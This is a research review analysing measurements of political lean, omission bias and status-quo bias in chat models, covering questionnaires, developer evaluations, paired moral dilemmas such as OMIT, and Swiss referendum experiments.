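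In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) asked 27 models for short essays on political statements and had another model rate how far each essay supported its statement. Most models scored as left-wing and liberal, even though they were not required to take a stance. GPT-5 mini scored −6.2 on the economic axis and −6.3 on the social one, and Llama 4 scored −6.4 and −4.7. GPT-4o was close to the centre on the economic axis, at −0.4, and scored −3.2 on the social one.

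Two of their results are probably artefacts of the scoring. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 0.4 on the economic axis and 2.4 on the social axis, which would make them economically centrist and somewhat authoritarian. Gurgurov and colleagues used a reconstruction of the Political Compass in which the axes start at 0.38 and 2.41, which round to the same scores. Essays that were neutral or declined the task would have added nothing to these starting values, so the scores more likely reflect a lack of stances than an authoritarian outlook.

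In the studies above, a rating model or a researcher decides what counts as left-wing. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, left that judgement to the public. They collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and showed them to about 10,000 Americans, who judged which way the answers slanted. On most of the questions, respondents from both parties saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models. Respondents saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral.

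This method captures what a questionnaire misses, including tone, emphasis and the choice of arguments. But its results depend on the audience. An answer that Americans consider left-wing might seem centrist in Sweden, and readers may see slant in an accurate statement that is awkward for their side. The study therefore measures how Americans perceive the answers and cannot determine whether an answer is fair.

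Developers have published their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks replies for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent better than their predecessors and that emotionally charged liberal questions had the strongest effect on objectivity. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Because that figure includes replies on non-political subjects, it is a poor measure of how often political replies are biased.

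Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and one for an essay supporting its Republican counterpart. A grading model checks whether both receive equally thorough and willing help. Across 1,350 pairs, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 per cent. The scores for other companies' models were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

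In both cases the developer tested its own products, chose the questions and used one of its own models as the main grader. Anthropic published its test questions, which makes independent checks easier, and ranked two competitors ahead of its own models, but the conflict of interest remains. The tests also measure something different from a questionnaire. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still choose the left-wing option when forced to pick one, so a high even-handedness score is compatible with the left lean that Sakhawat and colleagues found.

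A model's lean on a questionnaire may not carry over to other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues asked 26 models to rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and a model's questionnaire position did not significantly predict its errors. With so few models, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

### Existing rules and proposed changes

None of these instruments was designed to separate a preference for left-wing policies from an aversion to change. Many Political Compass statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", express a value without proposing a policy. Others mention a policy without specifying the current one. If a model disagrees that the rich are too highly taxed, its answer counts as left-wing whether it would keep current tax rates or raise them.

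Rewording the statements does not solve this problem. Ceron and colleagues negated their statements and reversed their meaning, and Faulborn and colleagues wrote politically opposite versions of theirs. These versions change which answer counts as left-wing, but the existing law stays the same. The developers' tests compare how a model treats the two political sides, but they also do not account for which side is defending the existing rule.

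The omission could make the left-lean score too high or too low, as in the voting age example, depending on whether a questionnaire's left-wing answers mostly call for change or mostly defend existing rules. Voting advice questionnaires from several countries could help distinguish these cases, since a policy that is already law in one country may be only a proposal in another. Researchers would have to record the current law for each statement and tell the model what it is.

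## What paired moral dilemmas show

Moral dilemmas can reveal a preference for inaction because researchers write into the story what happens if nobody acts, and can then reverse it. Political questionnaires rarely include this default, so they cannot reveal such a preference. The results suggest that many chat models prefer inaction, but the rates differ widely between models, and some of this apparent preference may be a tendency to answer "no".

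### Three comparisons with people

Cheung and colleagues compared chat models with people in three studies. A fourth study examined where the models' biases come from. According to 404 Media, the models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The researchers asked the models either to advise someone facing a dilemma or to answer as a human participant would.

Study 1 compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, in which a person can serve their own interest or the greater good. The other 13 were moral dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do more good overall than following it. The models were more altruistic than the people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, more than the people did.

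These two results may be connected. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it didn't. If those averages are representative, the models' extra altruism came almost entirely from cases where the altruistic option was to do nothing.

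404 Media's example of this result does not fit it. Someone hates their job, but the job helps a lot of people, and the question is either "do you quit?" or "do you stay?" Staying is the inactive choice under both wordings, but it means answering "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so the pair tests for a bias toward answering "no".

The researchers designed Study 2, which had 474 human participants, to separate the preference for inaction from the tendency to answer "no". They reworded the questions so that the same physical action went with "yes" in one version and "no" in another. The models again preferred inaction, and most of them, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. This study is the best evidence that the preference for inaction is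 more than a "no" bias, because the preference still appeared after the rewording.

In Study 3, Cheung and colleagues turned to everyday dilemmas, adapted from posts on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave the dilemmas to 491 people as well as the models. Dolan reports that the models still showed both biases strongly, while the people showed neither. According to 404 Media, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

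404 Media describes the paired questions as "am I in the wrong for doing X?" and "am I in the wrong if I don't do X?" Answering "no" to both is coherent, because a person can be blameless either way. If some of the questions took that form, part of the difference in "no" answers could mean that the models were more lenient than the people. Questions about what to do, such as whether to leave a call to help a roommate, do not have this problem.

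### How OMIT works

Thirteen moral dilemmas are too few to compare many models reliably or to identify which kinds of conflict bring out the bias. Lee and colleagues therefore built OMIT, a set of 218 paired dilemmas. They started with 680 scenarios from the most ambiguous part of MoralChoice, an existing collection of moral choices, and identified the option in each that amounted to doing nothing. A language model then rewrote each scenario in two versions with opposite defaults. After the researchers removed a few faulty records and the scenarios without a clear inactive option, 657 pairs remained.

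As in the deer story, nobody has started anything in one version, and in the other something will happen unless the person stops it. For example, a bank transfer will go through tomorrow morning, or a hospital committee is about to carry out a decision. Lee and colleagues excluded cases where a boss or commander is about to act, because a model might answer "no" out of deference to authority.

They next looked for scenarios on which moral philosophies conflict. A language model answered every pair in five roles:

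- a utilitarian, who seeks the greatest total well-being
- a Kantian, who follows rules that everyone could follow
- a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do
- a care ethicist, who puts relationships and dependent people first
- a contractualist, who looks for a choice that nobody could reasonably reject

Lee and colleagues kept only the 218 pairs in which at least one role favoured the same outcome in both versions and at least one other role favoured the opposite outcome in both. The deer story would qualify if the utilitarian wanted the deer killed both times and the Kantian wanted it left alive both times.

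The test itself does not use the five roles. A model receives the two versions separately and must answer "yes" or "no" without giving reasons. The model's answers about the deer can combine in four ways.

| "Will you have your friend kill the deer?" | "Will you stop your friend from killing it?" | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Omission bias: it holds back both times |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias: it steps in both times |
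| Yes | No | Consistent: the deer should die |
| No | Yes | Consistent: the deer should live |

The omission bias rate is the share of scenarios in which a model answers "no" twice, and the action bias rate is the share in which it answers "yes" twice. The remaining share is the consistent rate.

### How often models chose inaction twice

Lee and colleagues tested eight models in their main experiment and five more in a later one. The last column of the table, the overall share of "no" answers, equals the omission rate plus half the consistent rate, because omission-biased pairs contain two "no" answers and consistent pairs contain one.

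| Model | Omission bias (%) | Action bias (%) | Consistent (%) | "No" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 | 72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 | 71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 | 63 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 | 42 |
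| *Later experiment* | | | | |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 | 61 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76.2 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 | 59 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 | 49 |

The omission rate can mislead on its own, because a model that tossed a coin for every answer would score 25 per cent for both omission bias and action bias while preferring neither. An omission rate well above the action rate indicates a preference for inaction. By this standard, Gemma 3 12B has a very strong preference for inaction and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a moderate one. Grok 4.3 has none, since it answered "no" twice in 11.9 per cent of the scenarios but "yes" twice slightly more often. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly leans towards action.

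The rates also depend on how Lee and colleagues chose the scenarios. The eight main models averaged about 30 per cent omission bias on the 218 selected pairs, but only 17 per cent on a random sample of all 657 and 12 per cent on a sample of the rejected ones. The five later models averaged 16.6, 7.5 and 5.7 per cent on the same three sets. Simpler selection methods had less effect. Picking the longest scenarios made no reliable difference, and picking those with the most kinds of harm raised the rate only a little.

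OMIT's rates therefore don't estimate how often a model shows the bias when people ask it about right and wrong. Even the full set of 657 came from scenarios meant to be ambiguous. A plausible reason for the effect is that a mild bias towards inaction, like a bias towards "no", mostly changes close decisions. But the selected scenarios may be a better guide than the random sample to disputed laws and norms, since people with different moral outlooks often disagree about those too.

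### Larger models and different instructions

Lee and colleagues could compare two model sizes in three families, and in each family the larger model had the lower omission rate. The rate fell from 55.0 to 29.8 per cent in Gemma, from 49.1 to 11.0 in Llama and from 27.4 to 16.5 in Qwen. The action rate also fell in Llama and Qwen, so the larger models in those families did not simply replace a bias toward inaction with a bias toward action.

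Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the models within a family may differ in training as well as size. Lee and colleagues express the same reservation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini show a similar gap, 6.0 against 45.0 per cent, but OpenAI has not published their sizes.

Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the instructions. The table gives averages for the eight main models.

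| Instruction | Omission bias (%) | Action bias (%) | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
| Answer, imagine the reversed default, answer again | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning more than halved the average omission rate, but only half of that reduction came from more consistent answers. The rest became action bias. In Gemma 3 12B, an extreme case, the omission rate fell from 55.0 to 9.6 per cent while the action rate rose from 0.9 to 23.4 per cent.

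In one scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients for free. When Llama 3.1 70B answered directly, it would neither report the colleague nor withdraw a report that was about to go out. When it reasoned first, it gave most weight to the patients' need for medicine in both versions. It then answered "no" to reporting the colleague and "yes" to withdrawing the report, so the patients kept their supply either way.

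The instruction to imagine the reversed default worked least well, although it resembles the reversal test that philosophers recommend to people. Even for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest omission rate of the eight models when answering directly, the rate rose from 6.3 to 68.3 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that models often give a hasty "no" first and then reason in defence of it. That would also explain why arguing the opposite case made the results worse. They never showed a model both written versions side by side, so an explicit comparison might still help.

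They think the successful instructions work because a model does better when it settles on a moral principle before answering, but the evidence is mixed. They examined step-by-step reasoning in 517 cases where a model had shown omission bias when answering directly. With this reasoning, 270 cases became consistent, 174 kept the omission bias and 73 switched to action bias. Language about moral principles appeared in 60.7 per cent of the cases that became consistent and 61.6 per cent of those that switched to action bias. Such language is associated with moving away from omission bias, but it does not predict whether the new answers will be coherent. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, asking for a principle made the bias worse, raising the omission rate from 49.1 to 89.6 per cent.

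### Inaction or "no"

Doing nothing means answering "no" in every OMIT scenario, as it does in the two deer questions, so none of these figures can distinguish a preference for inaction from a bias toward answering "no".

The remedy is to reword each version so that doing nothing sometimes means answering "yes". The deer story then produces four questions, of which OMIT includes only the first and third.

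| Question | Default | Preference for inaction | "No" bias | Deer should die | Deer should live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will you have your friend kill the deer? | It lives | No | No | Yes | No |
| Will you have your friend hold off? | It lives | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Will you stop your friend from killing it? | It dies | No | No | No | Yes |
| Will you let your friend go ahead? | It dies | Yes | No | Yes | No |

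Let q₁ to q₄ be the shares of "yes" answers to these questions, in the order of the table. As with the voting age questions, each tendency then has a score from −1 to 1:

- preference for inaction = (q₂ + q₄ − q₁ − q₃) / 2
- "no" bias = 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄) / 2

The two scores add up to 1 − q₁ − q₃, which depends only on the two questions that OMIT includes and equals the omission rate minus the action rate. OMIT therefore measures the sum of the two tendencies, and no analysis of its answers can separate them.

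For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sum is 0.179 − 0.005, or about 0.17. This could reflect only a preference for inaction, only a "no" bias, or a larger "no" bias partly offset by a preference for action. Grok 4.3's sum is near zero, which could mean that it has neither tendency or that a "yes" bias cancels out a preference for inaction.

The prompting results also fail to separate a bias toward "no" from a preference for inaction. The instruction to state a moral principle told the model not to use the words "yes" or "no" in stating it, which could weaken a "no" bias as easily as a preference for inaction. The two instructions that raised the omission rate both asked for an early yes-or-no answer. If a "no" bias determined that answer and the model then stuck to it, the rate would rise even without a reluctance to act.

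Claude Sonnet 4.5 also appears in Huang's experiments on the "no" bias, which cover 20 dilemmas, some of them from Cheung and colleagues. Huang asked the model, in separate questions, whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed that action. With its extended reasoning switched off and "yes" printed before "no", Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to both questions every time. About a quarter of that came from a preference for the option printed last, and most of the rest came from a preference for the word "no" itself. Huang notes that the estimate is based on fewer usable answers than planned.

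A "no" bias of that size would be larger than the total of 0.17 that OMIT recorded for the same model. If it had carried over in full, Sonnet 4.5 would need a strong preference for action to bring the total down to 0.17. More likely, the "no" bias depends on the type of question, and "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" trigger it much more than "will you stop your friend?" In that case, researchers cannot correct OMIT's figures by subtracting a "no" bias measured elsewhere. They need to measure both tendencies in the same scenarios.

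Huang's experiments cannot do this either, because they change the form of the question but not the story, so the default stays the same. Huang let the models state their decisions in free text, without answer options, and had a second model record each decision. Recording models from two different families agreed in 99.3 per cent of the cases they both scored. The decisions also correlated with the models' numerical ratings of the same options, typically at 0.87. Researchers could avoid the problem by giving models OMIT's two versions in this way, since "no" would no longer be an answer option.

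### Why GPT-4o looks different in the two studies

GPT-4o was the exception to the "no" bias in the early version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, and it has the lowest omission rate of the 13 models in OMIT. This would be expected if OMIT's omission rates reflect a "no" bias as well as any preference for inaction. It suggests that the "no" bias accounts for part of the high omission rates of some other models.

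The "no" bias does not explain everything. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* exempts GPT-4o only from the "no" bias, not from the preference for inaction. But in OMIT, GPT-4o's omission rate minus its action rate is −0.03. If GPT-4o really has no "no" bias, its preference for inaction in those scenarios must be about zero.

The difference may come from the dilemmas, since the 13 in Cheung and colleagues' first study all set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule, while OMIT covers ten kinds of philosophical conflict. Lee and colleagues found that the models most prone to the bias often had higher omission rates in conflicts involving utilitarianism. The instructions also differed. Cheung and colleagues asked for advice or for a participant's answer, while Lee and colleagues asked for the model's own decision. The two teams may also have used different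 releases of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated several times under the same name.

GPT-4o may not be fully exempt from the "no" bias either. In 404 Media's figures for the Reddit dilemmas, the smallest difference between "yes" and "no" among the four models, which included GPT-4o, was 9.8 points, about twice the difference for people.

### Whether the paired versions are equivalent

Classifying two "no" answers as a bias assumes that only the default has changed. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation if nobody had scheduled it, even though the patient's condition and the risks are the same in both cases.

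A doctor might reply that if an operation is already scheduled, somebody qualified has probably examined the patient and recommended it. Someone who knows nothing else about the case could reasonably defer to that judgement, and could just as reasonably hesitate to book an operation that no one had recommended. This reason would not apply if the scenario said that someone without medical knowledge had made the booking.

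Some other scenarios raise similar doubts. In one, a struggling person owes an old debt to a relative who is now rich. In one version, the person must decide whether to start repaying, and in the other, whether to cancel a transfer they have already scheduled. Cancelling means reversing a recent decision as well as keeping the money, and some people would see a moral difference there. In the deer story, stopping the friend means overruling someone who knows how to kill a deer humanely.

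These doubts do not make omission bias an illusion, because a good reason to respect what is already under way would have to apply in about half of all scenarios to explain Gemma 3 12B's answers. The doubts matter more for models with low rates, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which such reasons would need to apply in fewer than one scenario in five. Comparing scenarios where a person chose to start the process and scenarios where it began by accident or automatically could show how much of the rate such reasons explain.

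### How wording changes moral answers

Models' moral answers can also change for reasons unrelated to inaction. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models were highly sensitive to small differences in presentation, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements, which were based on a single format, do not hold up.

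A question worded the same way for models and people can be fair to both and still push the models in a direction it does not push people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used the same wording to keep the comparison direct, but it acknowledges that a model may still prefer a particular label or position on the page, and it includes additional checks for this.

Models' answers to the trolley problem can depend heavily on the prompt. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for several. With a wider range of prompts, reasoning models still tend to give more utilitarian answers to the version in which stopping the trolley means pushing a man to his death. But they often refuse to answer, and some of the answers they do give are less utilitarian.

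In the largest of these tests, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault in 2,939 everyday conflicts, taken from the same Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues had used. They then altered the posts without changing the conflict. Removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail changed the verdict 7.5 per cent of the time. This is mostly ordinary inconsistency, since the models gave different verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they judged the same post repeatedly.

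Changing the narrator's point of view had a much larger effect, altering 24.3 per cent of verdicts. Short additions also shifted blame in predictable directions. Narrators received more blame when they mentioned that other people thought they had overreacted, and often when they insisted they had done nothing wrong.

The format of the question mattered most. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared two structured formats, which asked for a verdict and an explanation, with one that gave the model only the story. The structured formats agreed 67.6 per cent of the time, and all three formats agreed in only 35.7 per cent of cases. These figures probably overstate the instability for an average post. The researchers chose equal numbers of posts for four kinds of verdict, including "nobody was at fault", which was especially likely to change. Another model also had to convert the free-form answers into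 verdicts, and two people who did this for 100 answers agreed only 66.1 per cent of the time.

In paired dilemmas, random inconsistency makes two "no" answers and two "yes" answers more common by about the same amount, so it cannot explain why Gemma 3 12B answered "no" twice 60 times as often as it answered "yes" twice. It could explain most of GPT-4o's inconsistent pairs, which are rare and split almost evenly between the two. A systematic pull towards a particular word or answer position is more serious because it can look like a preference for inaction.

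### Dilemmas about laws and institutions

Very little of this evidence concerns changes to laws. In the clearest case, a dilemma described by Dolan, the models tended to advise against legalising a practice with public health benefits. Cheung and colleagues' main results are averages over many dilemmas, most of them about what one person should do, so the size of the average bias is weak evidence of how strongly the models resisted legalisation.

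Institutions appear in OMIT mainly as the party that will act unless somebody intervenes, such as a hospital committee or a court. The scenario about free medicine involves a law, but the question is whether to report a colleague who breaks it, not whether parliament should change it. Lee and colleagues break down their results by philosophical conflict rather than by subject, so their figures do not show whether omission bias differs between public and private decisions.

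There are reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Changing a law affects many people and is hard to undo, which could make a model more cautious. But fine-tuned models often have firm, consistent positions on well-known political issues, which would make the default matter less. The objection about scheduled operations is also stronger for laws. If a new law takes effect next month unless parliament stops it, parliament has usually already debated and passed it, which is a reason to let it proceed that does not apply to an unapproved proposal.

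A paired test for laws would need to avoid that difference. The four voting age questions would avoid it if each country had a bill to change its voting age and both bills were at the same stage of debate.

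## What votes on real proposals show

Referendums involve an existing law and a proposal to change it, which political questionnaires usually leave out. Swiss citizens vote on such proposals up to four times a year, and a "no" almost always keeps the law as it is. In a June 2026 preprint, Barmettler gave chat models both a Swiss political questionnaire and a series of real ballot proposals, so readers can compare a model's stated positions with its votes.

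### The questionnaire

Barmettler analysed 67 questions from the questionnaire that Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice service, wrote for the 2023 national election. The four possible answers, "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no", count as 100, 75, 25 and 0 points. Each prompt was in German and included Smartvote's background notes and arguments for and against. Barmettler queried 72 models and kept 66, after removing a duplicate and the models that left too many questions unanswered.

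The comparison group consisted of 184 members of the lower house of parliament who had filled in the same questionnaire. They belong to six parties. From left to right, these are the Social Democrats (SP), the Greens, the Green Liberals (GLP), Die Mitte ("the Centre"), the Liberals (FDP) and the People's Party (SVP). A model's agreement with a party is:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (m − p)² / 100²)

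Here m is the model's answer to a question and p is the average answer of the party's members. The score runs from 100, when all answers are identical, to 0, when every question has a "yes" on one side and a "no" on the other. Because the formula squares the differences, mild disagreement lowers the score only a little, so "rather yes" against "rather no" on every question still gives 75.

Barmettler then measured whether agreement rises or falls from left to right, using a rank correlation. Number the parties from 1 to 6 from left to right, and number them again from the lowest agreement (1) to the highest (6). If d is the difference between a party's two numbers, the correlation is:

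ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 35

Values of ρ range from −1, for a model whose agreement drops with every step to the right, to +1, for one whose agreement rises with every step. The eight models that also voted in the referendums averaged −0.77, so their agreement mostly fell from left to right, as expected from earlier questionnaire research. The 66 models were significantly to the left of parliament in 9 of 13 policy areas. The exceptions were security, foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and the media.

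A position to the left of parliament's average can still be fairly central. Barmettler mapped members of parliament so that those who answer alike lie close together, and the average model was nearest to the GLP and Die Mitte. For 37 of the 66 models, agreement with the parties did not fall steadily from left to right, most often because it peaked at the GLP.

### The referendums

The second half of the study covers 48 federal votes from March 2021 to March 2026. For each vote, the model received the title, the date and text from the government's booklet, and had to answer only "yes" or "no". The main analysis uses German prompts with the booklet's short summary. Barmettler repeated the test in French, Italian and Romansh, and with longer extracts that added background and then both sides' arguments. He tested nine flagship models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the questions in the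 main condition, which left eight.

For the referendums, agreement with a party means the percentage of votes on which the model followed the party's official recommendation. On this measure, the average ρ was +0.34. Compared with the questionnaire, agreement with the SP fell by 37 percentage points and agreement with the FDP by only 6, although Barmettler warns that the change from four answer options to two affects the size of these drops. The models agreed with the SP 4 points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less in the referendums. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte in the referendums, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most with the GLP.

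A positive ρ does not mean that the models voted with the right. A model that agrees most with Die Mitte, followed by the FDP, the GLP, the SP, the Greens and finally the SVP, has a ρ of 0.03. If the SVP moves up to fourth place, ahead of the two left-wing parties, ρ rises to 0.54. Both rankings are centrist, and the reported average lies between these two values.

All eight models moved in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to move either way, this would happen only 2 times in 256, which gives the p-value of 0.008 that Barmettler reports. But all eight voted on the same 48 proposals, and Barmettler compared them with the same party recommendations, so an unusual set of proposals could have shifted them all. The p-value is a reason to expect that other models would shift on these proposals, but only weak evidence that models would shift on different ones.

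A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict how far left it voted (the correlation was −0.25), though with eight models, only a very strong relationship would have been detectable.

### Two models that rejected nearly everything

The table gives Barmettler's results for the main condition, except in the last column, which compares the four languages. A close vote is one in which the winning side had at most 55 per cent of the vote.

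| Model | "Yes" votes (%) | Matched the result (%) | Matched close results (%) | Same answer in all languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 97.9 | 92.3 | 97.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 95.8 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45 | 85.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Command A | 50 | 79.2 | 53.8 | 77.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 72.9 | 61.5 | 58.3 |
| Mistral Large | 17 | 70.8 | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54 | 69.6 | 38.5 | 81.2 |
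| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 60.4 | 53.8 | 83.3 |

Barmettler classified "yes" as the progressive answer on 23 of the proposals and as the conservative answer on 17. Grok voted "no" on 91 per cent of the progressive proposals and 94 per cent of the conservative ones, and Mistral did so on 78 and 88 per cent. A left-leaning voter would have accepted most of the progressive proposals and rejected most of the conservative ones, so any such lean had very little influence on these two models' votes.

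Mistral accepted 5 of the 23 progressive proposals and 2 of the 17 conservative ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but a modest left lean could still produce these numbers. Such a lean is hard to detect with so few proposals and a model that rejects most of them.

The other six models voted "yes" between 45 and 65 per cent of the time, and none differed significantly from 50 per cent. Their "no" rates were near 50 per cent for both progressive and conservative proposals. The votes therefore show a bias toward the status quo in only two of the eight models. Barmettler concludes more broadly that chat models vote like a cautious civil servant, and Barmettler's web summary, *The Invisible Coalition Partner* (2026), calls their bias on referendums "status-quo-favoring".

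Half is also an arbitrary standard, since the right share of "yes" votes depends on what is on the ballot. The GLP's *Parolenspiegel* (2026) allows a comparison because it lists the party's recommendations and the results. Voters accepted 22 of the 48 proposals (46 per cent), and the GLP recommended "yes" on 28 of the 46 where it took a side (61 per cent). The six models therefore supported change about as often as Swiss voters did, and mostly less often than the GLP.

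Rejecting proposals from both sides doesn't necessarily reflect an aversion to change. Someone who thinks the pension system is about right will oppose both higher pensions and a later retirement age. This could explain some of Grok's votes, but hardly all of them. The match rates imply that all three of Grok's "yes" votes went to proposals that voters accepted, so Grok rejected 19 of the 22 accepted proposals, while Mistral rejected 14.

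Mistral's eight "yes" votes also went only to proposals that passed. If it had chosen eight proposals at random, the chance that all of them had passed would have been less than one in a thousand. Its votes evidently depended on something about the proposals, or on memorized results, with a high threshold for voting "yes".

### Change aversion or "no"

Barmettler attributes the two models' votes to change aversion, but a bias toward answering "no" could also explain them. Referendums are votes on whether to change the law, never on whether to keep it, so they cover only the first two of the four voting age questions. If p₁ is the share of "yes" votes on progressive proposals and p₂ the share on conservative ones, the scores for change aversion and "no" bias add up to 1 − p₁ − p₂. The sum is 0.85 for Grok and 0.66 for Mistral. The votes don't show how much of it comes from each tendency, and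 OMIT has the same problem with inaction.

Answers in other languages provide a clue. The table gives the percentage of "yes" votes for four of the models.

| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| Mistral Large | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 |

Mistral refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions, so its 82 per cent "yes" rate comes from about 28 answers. It may have refused mainly the proposals it would otherwise have rejected. But even if every refusal counted as a "no", the "yes" rate would be about 48 per cent, nearly three times the German one. The laws and the proposals were the same in every language, so a stable aversion to changing the law should have produced similar rates. Much of Mistral's apparent caution in German therefore seems to come from how it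 answers yes-or-no questions in that language. Llama's 94 per cent in Italian looks like the same kind of effect, but toward "yes".

Grok rejected most proposals in all four languages, which is consistent with both change aversion and a general habit of rejecting whatever a prompt proposes.

The three votes on the Covid-19 law are a partial exception to the rule that "no" keeps the law. Parliament had put the measures into force as urgent legislation before the votes, so a "yes" kept them and a "no" would have ended them early. A model that avoids change should therefore have voted "yes", while a model biased toward "no" should have voted "no". Three votes are too few to settle which explanation is right, but Barmettler has published the data, so other researchers could check how Grok and Mistral answered.

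### Why all eight models moved towards the centre

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models reject more proposals when given specific bills with costs than when given a questionnaire about principles. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less, even if its left-right views have not changed.

This fits Grok and Mistral but does not easily explain the other six models, which moved in the same direction while accepting about half the proposals or more (65 per cent for Llama). These models might still have said "yes" more readily on the questionnaire, which Barmettler could check by comparing their rates of "yes" answers there.

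The prompts also make it hard to attribute the models' caution to counterarguments. The questionnaire prompts included arguments on both sides, while the main referendum prompts included only the booklet's summary, so counterarguments should have made the questionnaire answers more cautious. Adding background and arguments to the referendum prompts changed little for most models, which gave the same votes across the three versions 81 to 96 per cent of the time. Grok, however, became more willing to accept change, and its share of "yes" votes rose from 6 to 25 per cent among the 36 proposals it answered with the full text.

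The questionnaire is also fairly concrete. The Smartvote candidate profiles *Harry Lütolf* and *Marcello Meier* include questions on raising the retirement age to 67, paying more in health insurance subsidies and taxing married couples separately. Swiss voters decided on proposals about all three subjects between 2024 and 2026. Comparing a model's answers to the questionnaire and to the proposals on these subjects would be a better test than comparing two different lists, because it would hold the subject constant.

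The health insurance example suggests another explanation. A moderate who wants somewhat larger subsidies agrees with the SP when Smartvote asks whether the federal government should pay more. In June 2024, Swiss voters rejected an initiative to cap premiums at 10 per cent of a person's income. Without changing their views, the same moderate might have found that too expensive and voted against it, as the GLP recommended. A model near the GLP and Die Mitte, where Barmettler's map places the average model, could side with the left on mild questions and with the centre on ambitious proposals.

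The scoring may also contribute. Reducing four answers to two can reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it lowers agreement overall but cannot change their order. For example, a model might answer three questions "rather yes", "rather yes" and "yes". Party A answers "rather no", "rather no" and "yes", and party B answers "rather yes", "rather yes" and "no". On the questionnaire's scale, the model agrees more with A (83) than with B (67). If "rather yes" counts as "yes" and "rather no" as "no", the model agrees with A on one question and with B on two. It is unknown whether this happened in the Swiss data, but it would be easy to check by rescoring the questionnaire with two answers.

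### Whether the models remembered the results

Swiss referendums receive a lot of press coverage, so the models' training data may have included the results. The title and date in each prompt would have made the vote easy to recognise.

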